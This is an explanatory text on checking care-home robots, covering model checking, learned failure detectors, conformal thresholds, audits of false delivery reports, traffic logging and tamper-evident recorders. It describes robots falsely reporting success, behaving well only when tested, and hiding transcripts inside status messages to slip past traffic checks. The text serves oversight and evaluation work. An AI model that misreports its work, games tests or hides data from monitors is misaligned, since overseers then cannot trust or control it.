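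Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that collecting stakeholders' values isn't enough to guarantee that a machine's ethical reasoning is correct, partly because some dilemmas have no agreed solution. People also forget to mention things they take for granted. Everyone in a care home might ask for truthful reports from its robot within ten minutes, and the engineers might prove that the robot always sends them. But if nobody specified who should receive them, the robot could send every report to a nurse who had gone home.

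### Turning a helpful robot into a harmful one

A proof also applies only to the program the engineers checked. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed how small a change can reverse a robot's behaviour. They used two Nao robots, a helper and one that played a person choosing between two buttons. One button brought a reward and the other a penalty, and only the helper knew which was which. About once a second, the helper evaluated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either one. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up and gave each robot a score that rose with its distance from the penalty button.

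The researchers then changed the single line of code that turned the two scores into a decision:

| Version | What the robot maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's score | Pointed to the right button if the person was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Walked to the right button itself, ignoring the person |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's score | Pointed to the wrong button if the person was heading for the right one |

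The experiment shows that a robot can use the same abilities to help or harm someone. To give good advice, the helper has to predict what a person will do and know what she would lose by doing it. A robot without this knowledge could still hurt her, but changing one line of code wouldn't enable it to choose the advice that harms her most. A care-home robot that can predict when the nurse will check a dish could use this to warn her about missed doses, or to give false reports only when she won't check. The experiment doesn't show how easily a robot could mislead real people, because the "person" in it was programmed to follow the helper's advice.

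Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone can't prevent such misuse and that laws are needed. They consider making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server before operating, but doubt that this would deter determined designers or hackers.

Model checking could detect the change, since a search of the aggressive version would soon find a run in which it points to the wrong button. But somebody has to run that search on the program installed in the robot, and a dishonest maker won't. The care home could have an independent inspector confirm after every update that the installed program is the one the engineers checked.

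### Learned skills in checkable plans

Model checking an agent requires readable beliefs and plans, which a vision-language-action model lacks. Engineers also can't search all the images its camera might produce. If such a model controls everything the robot does, from gripping a cup to announcing its delivery, engineers can't use model checking to prove properties of the robot's decisions.

Some researchers therefore use learning for the movements and keep an explicit plan for the decisions. In his October 2026 dissertation, Quartey explains that neither is enough alone, because planning systems have traditionally depended on engineers to describe each skill by hand, while learned skills give only weak guarantees about what will happen and why.

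His system PACTS learns skills that generate the next stretch of movement and, at the same time, predict which facts will be true, such as whether the robot is holding a book. A planner can use these predictions to combine skills in new orders, track the robot's progress and replan if something goes wrong. Another of his systems, REALM, keeps an editable three-dimensional model of the scene. It predicts what a planned movement will change and updates the model, so that the robot doesn't plan its next task as if a cup it has moved were still in its old place.

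In the care home, a learned skill for handing over a cup could also predict whether the resident has the cup. A short, readable program could let the robot report "delivered" only if the prediction is yes, and engineers could prove that the program always follows this rule. The robot would then satisfy the sincerity clause, with the prediction treated as its belief.

The report's accuracy would depend on the learned prediction, which only trials can test. The skill produces the movement and the prediction together, so one misread image might make both wrong. A separate sensor, such as a second camera aimed at the resident's hand, would be a better check.

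The plan also leaves out much of what a learned skill does. A plan might include the step "go to room 12" with the effect "robot is in room 12". If the learned skill for getting there goes through room 9, both the step and its effect are still correct. Engineers could add "robot is in room 9" to the facts that the skill has to predict, but they would have to think of it first. Quartey claims only that people can assess such robots "under the assumptions of their models".

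## Checking learned robots in use

Engineers can't search the decisions of a vision-language-action model before use, but they can check the model while it works. They can record the images and instructions the network receives, the numbers it computes from them, the movements it outputs, and what then happens in the room. A runtime monitor is a program that checks some of this data and reacts when the robot breaks a stated condition.

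The simplest monitors enforce rules that people can write down. To enforce the bedroom clause, a separate program could compare the robot's position with the rooms it is allowed to enter, and stop the robot before it goes through the wrong door. If the position may be wrong by 20 centimetres and the robot needs another 30 to stop, the monitor has to act half a metre before the door. In a narrow corridor, this would also stop a robot that was only passing, so the monitor has to account for the robot's direction. Engineers can prove that a program like this sends the stop command whenever the rule requires it, whatever movements the network produces. But nobody can write an equally clear rule for recognising that a cup is about to slip.

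### Learning to recognise failure

Researchers train detectors for such failures on examples. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that uses the numbers inside the robot's own network. The researchers ran several vision-language-action models on many tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure. At every step, they recorded the numbers from the network's last layer, just before the network turns them into a movement. They trained a much smaller network to convert these numbers into a failure score. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

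In one simulated test, the numbers from failing runs ended up in the same region whatever the task, which suggested that a detector trained on some tasks could recognise failures in others. Failing and successful runs differed less clearly on a real robot arm, which the researchers tested on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a lid on a pot, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The detector scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success 87% of the time for tasks it had trained on and 64% of the time for new ones. Guessing would give 50%.

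Tests like this can easily make a detector look better than it is. In one simulator, successful runs ended as soon as the robot finished, while failed runs continued until the time limit. A detector that only measured elapsed time would have looked perfect, so the researchers compared all runs of a task over the same length of time.

Other detectors have the network produce several plans from the same image and raise an alarm if the plans differ too much. This requires no recordings of failures, but it is slow. In tests reported in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), one such method took 224 milliseconds per check, compared with 67 for an ordinary step of the robot's network. This approach can also miss errors when the network produces the same wrong plan every time.

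A warning is most useful before the robot does damage, so *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify the moment when a run starts to fail. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on the part of each failed run before the mistake. They reasoned that later images show what failure looks like but not what leads to it. On their main simulated benchmark, other ways of labelling the runs reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average.

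They also tested the detector on a real arm with eight tabletop tasks and scored it on how many failures it caught in time at various false-alarm rates. It scored 48 out of 100 on familiar tasks but only 26 on unfamiliar ones, where raising alarms at random from the start would score 20. The results varied a lot between tests. Gemini, an AI model, labelled the start of each failure from the videos, so some of these times may be wrong.

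Liu and colleagues try to give a warning even earlier. One part of their monitor scores the current camera image. A second part predicts how the robot's next planned movement will change the scene, and scores the predicted scene before the robot moves. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. On a real robot, it was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. In simulation, they checked that the second part used the planned movement by giving it movements from other runs of the same task. Its balanced accuracy fell from 76.4% to 66.5%.

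### How many alarms are real

Balanced accuracy gives failures and successes equal weight, but a robot in a care home should succeed far more often than it fails. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 deliveries fail, and a detector catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of successes. It will catch 18 failures and raise 49 false alarms, so 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27%, will be real.

Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula. If *π* is the share of tasks that fail, then

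P(failure, given an alarm) = *π* × detection rate / [*π* × detection rate + (1 − *π*) × false-alarm rate]

The paper's own detector did much worse than the imaginary one. The table applies that detector's average rates from simulation, with the threshold set for 10% false alarms, to the same 1,000 deliveries. It leaves out alarms that came after the failure.

| Detector | Failures caught in time | False alarms on successes | Total alarms | Real alarms |
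|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary | 90% | 5% | 67 | 18 (27%) |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, familiar tasks | 53.4% | 9.3% | 102 | 11 (10%) |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, unfamiliar tasks | 35.3% | 15.6% | 160 | 7 (4%) |

They also calculate a guaranteed minimum for the share of alarms that are real. This was between 58% and 71% in their tests, where more than half of the simulated runs failed, which is why it was so high. One of their settings is guaranteed to catch at least 35% of failures in time, with false alarms on at most 20% of successes. In their tests, this meant that at least 71% of alarms would be real, but in a home where 2% of deliveries fail, the guaranteed minimum would be only 3.4%. A buyer who sees such a figure should therefore ask how often the robot failed in the tests.

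Whether a home can tolerate many false alarms depends on what each one triggers. At 40 deliveries a day, the imaginary detector would raise fewer than three alarms a day. If an alarm only makes the robot pause and look again, it causes little disruption. If it calls the nurse, nearly three-quarters of her trips will be unnecessary, and she may start to ignore the alarms. At best, if every alarm came early enough for someone to correct the problem, the detector would reduce failures from 20 to 2 per 1,000 deliveries.

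### Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold from past cases so that errors of one kind stay below a limit. To limit false alarms to 10%, engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 successful deliveries that the detector did not train on.
2. For each delivery, note the highest failure score it reached at any moment.
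3. Put the 99 scores in order and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.

If the next successful delivery is like the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It exceeds the 90th smallest of the old scores in only 10 of those positions, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. In general, with *n* cases and an error limit *α*, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

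A small collection of successes isn't enough to set a threshold for a strict limit. With 12 successful deliveries and a 5% limit, the formula sets the threshold at the 13th smallest of 12 scores. That score doesn't exist, so the detector could never raise an alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues had this problem on their real robot, with only 12 to 14 successes for setting each threshold.

The 10% is also an average over all the sets of cases engineers might have gathered. If the 99 deliveries recorded in one home happened to be unusually smooth, the threshold could be set too low and the robot would raise more false alarms than expected. In simulated tests with a 10% limit, Podolinsky and colleagues found an average false-alarm rate of 9.3% on familiar tasks, but only 8 of 14 test set-ups stayed within the limit.

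This calculation does not limit the number of missed failures. A detector that produced random scores would keep false alarms to 10% but catch only about 10% of failures. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore use a stricter method that needs examples of failures as well as successes. For each possible threshold, it counts the failures that had no timely alarm and the successes that had an alarm. It accepts a threshold only if the counts are strong evidence that both error rates are within their limits.

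The method supplies a threshold only if one passes. With false alarms limited to 10%, it found none for any of the 14 set-ups. With a limit of 20% and a guarantee of catching 35% of failures in time, it found a threshold for seven of them. On familiar tasks, both the limit and the guarantee held in all seven. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit held in five of the seven and the guarantee in four. It helps a care home to know, before buying a detector, that nobody can support the guarantee it wants.

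Collecting the failures may be the hardest part. Podolinsky and colleagues used 92 to 120 failures for each threshold. If 2% of deliveries in a home fail, collecting 100 failures would take about 5,000 deliveries, or 125 days. Engineers could stage failures to save time, but these may differ from failures that occur in normal use.

### When new cases differ from old ones

All of these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to decide when to reword a robot's instructions, describes this assumption as the old and new examples coming from the same distribution. Suppose the home collected its 99 deliveries in summer. In December, there are paper chains in the corridor and the lights are on by four. These changes may raise the failure scores of good deliveries, and the 10% limit is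 no longer guaranteed.

This happened in *SAFE*, which set thresholds on some tasks and tested them on others. In three of its five groups of tests, the detector raised more false alarms than the limit allowed. The paper still presents the method as a principled way to choose a threshold.

One remedy is to make the old cases more varied. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects to scenes, reworded instructions and ran the robot again. They used the new runs to train the detector and set its threshold. The resulting detector separated failures from successes better than SAFE did in two simulated and two real-robot comparisons.

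The improved detector still performed poorly in at least one case. For one robot model on a real arm, the new method raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54, but flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. F1 is high only if most alarms are real and the detector catches most failures. Variety also helps only with changes that someone thought to include, so rewording "bring her tablets" a hundred ways won't prepare a detector for a resident's new dog.

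### Asking for help

A robot can use the same method to decide when to ask for clarification. Suppose a resident asks for "the tablets I take before bed", and the robot's language model assigns 55% confidence to the white dish, 35% to the blue dish and 10% to a box on the shelf. Engineers have already tested the model on 99 requests whose correct answers they knew. For each request, they subtracted the model's confidence in the correct answer from 100%. If the 90th smallest result was 70%, the robot keeps every option with at least 30% confidence. The two dishes remain, so it asks which one she means. If only one option had remained, the robot would have fetched it.

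For requests like the old ones, the correct option stays on the list at least 90% of the time. The robot therefore makes a mistake on at most 10% of requests, provided that people answer its questions correctly. But if it asks about half of all requests, the mistakes could all be among those it handles without asking, and up to 20% of its choices there would be wrong. A resident with dementia may also answer incorrectly, so it would be better for the robot to ask the nurse about medicine.

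This approach has an advantage over telling a model to ask when it is unsure, because it also makes the robot ask when the model is often confidently wrong. Such a model will have given very little confidence to many of the correct answers in the test. The cut-off will then be so low that several options usually remain, and the robot will ask constantly. That would annoy people, but it is safer than fetching the wrong tablets without asking. The approach doesn't help with requests that the robot understands but should refuse, such as a request for a second dose.

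### Comparing reports with what happened

None of these methods checks whether a robot tells people the truth about its failures. A detector could raise an alarm inside the robot while the robot still told the nurse that everything was fine. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses the word "assurance" for any property or behaviour of a machine that raises or lowers a user's trust. One of his examples is a vehicle that tells its operator that a mission isn't going as expected. A false report of success also fits this definition, so a maker can't show that its robot is honest just by showing that it gives assurances.

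Learned robots can easily produce false reports without anyone intending it. In the simulated tests for *SAFE*, two models missed the object they were supposed to pick up and went on to the placing movement anyway. If a robot like this treated reaching the last step as proof of success, it would report a delivery while the tablets were still in the medicine room.

To check a robot's reports about the tablets it delivers, a care home needs a sensor that the robot doesn't control. A scale under the dish could show whether the tablets are gone, but not whether the resident swallowed them. A nurse can check that in person for a sample of deliveries. The robot's camera is a poor check, because a napkin that hides the tablets from the robot will also hide them from anyone who watches the recording.

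The home is more likely to catch false reports if it checks deliveries where the tablets were left untaken. Suppose residents leave their tablets on 10% of evenings, and the robot reports one in five of these cases as "given". A nurse who checks 20 random deliveries has only about a 33% chance of finding a false report (1 − 0.98^20). If residents agree to leave dummy tablets in the dish on 20 evenings, the chance rises to about 99% (1 − 0.8^20). The robot must not be able to tell these evenings from ordinary ones, or it might behave well only during tests, like the robot that stayed out of bedrooms when a nurse was in the corridor.

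The home should count how many failures the robot reports as successes, because overall accuracy doesn't show this. The robot in the example reports 98% of deliveries correctly, but it reports a fifth of its failures as successes.

A second sensor can show that a report was false but not whether it was sincere. A failure detector could provide a clue. If the robot's internal failure score was high when it reported "given", the network had information that conflicted with the report, and the part that wrote the report ignored it. If the score was low, the robot may have made an honest mistake. This is weak evidence, because a failure score isn't a belief, and current detectors often give misleading scores on unfamiliar tasks. But engineers could use it to decide whether to check the camera or the report-writing code first.

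### Finding data that nobody mentioned

A robot can report every tablet truthfully and still send recordings out of the building, which would be a form of hidden state deception. The failure score won't show this, because the robot is still doing its task well. The care home has to check the network connection. It can route all the robot's traffic through a device that logs when the robot connects, which address it contacts and how much it sends. The home can then compare the log with what the maker has told customers and what the residents and staff in the recordings have been told.

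Encryption hides what a robot sends, but the amount of traffic can still show that it is sending more than its maker disclosed. Suppose the maker discloses a status message of 1 kilobyte every minute, or about 1.4 megabytes a day. An hour of video at 1 megabit per second would add 450 megabytes and stand out. A transcript would be much harder to spot, because ten thousand words of a resident's conversation take up only about 60 kilobytes, which the robot could spread across its status messages without making the traffic look unusual.

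The log also does not record data that the robot sends through its own mobile connection or stores until a technician collects it. To rule out both, an inspector would need access to the robot's hardware and software, which the home could make a condition of buying the robot.

### Recorders for investigating accidents

When something has gone wrong, investigators need to know what the robot received and did. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose, and a robot could carry a similar device. For the evening tablets, it would have to store:

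- the request and the camera images, with the time of each;
- the movements that the network produced and those the robot actually made;
- the failure scores, the threshold and any alarms;
- every report, including ticks on the chart and signal lights;
- the version of the software, and whether a remote operator was in control.

The recorder should be separate from the program that controls the robot, so that a fault in the program can't change the record. The recorder can also attach a code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. If somebody edits or removes an entry, the codes after it will no longer match. Someone who controls the recorder could recalculate all the codes, so the home should regularly send the latest one to an outside party.

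If investigators have the exact version of a learned robot's network, they can also experiment with it. Suppose the robot reported "given" while the tablets were still in the dish. The investigators can run the recorded images through the network again, then run a copy edited to show an empty dish. If the report is the same both times, the network probably wasn't using the contents of the dish. If the report changes, the network was responding to the contents but had linked them to the wrong report.

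A recorder in a bedroom is also a serious intrusion. The home could have it overwrite the images after a few days unless someone reports an incident, and require two people to unlock them. A short period protects residents' privacy, but a false report may go unnoticed for weeks, after the images have been overwritten. The reports and failure scores take up little space and reveal less than the images, so the home could keep them longer.

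### Deceptions that leave no trace

Some deceptions would pass all of these checks. For example, the evasive answer "I delivered them at eight" would match the data from the scale, camera and recorder, and only a person reading the whole conversation might notice that it is misleading.

Engineers cannot use a sensor to determine whether a robot's "I missed you" is deceptive, but they could check whether the robot behaved differently while the resident was away.

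The checks are also weak against a maker that controls them. A company could train its failure detector to ignore failures that would embarrass it, or design the recorder to leave out one camera. The record would then be accurate and consistent, with no sign that anything was missing. An inspector can guard against this by checking that every camera on the robot appears in the recording and by staging a few failures of her own choosing.
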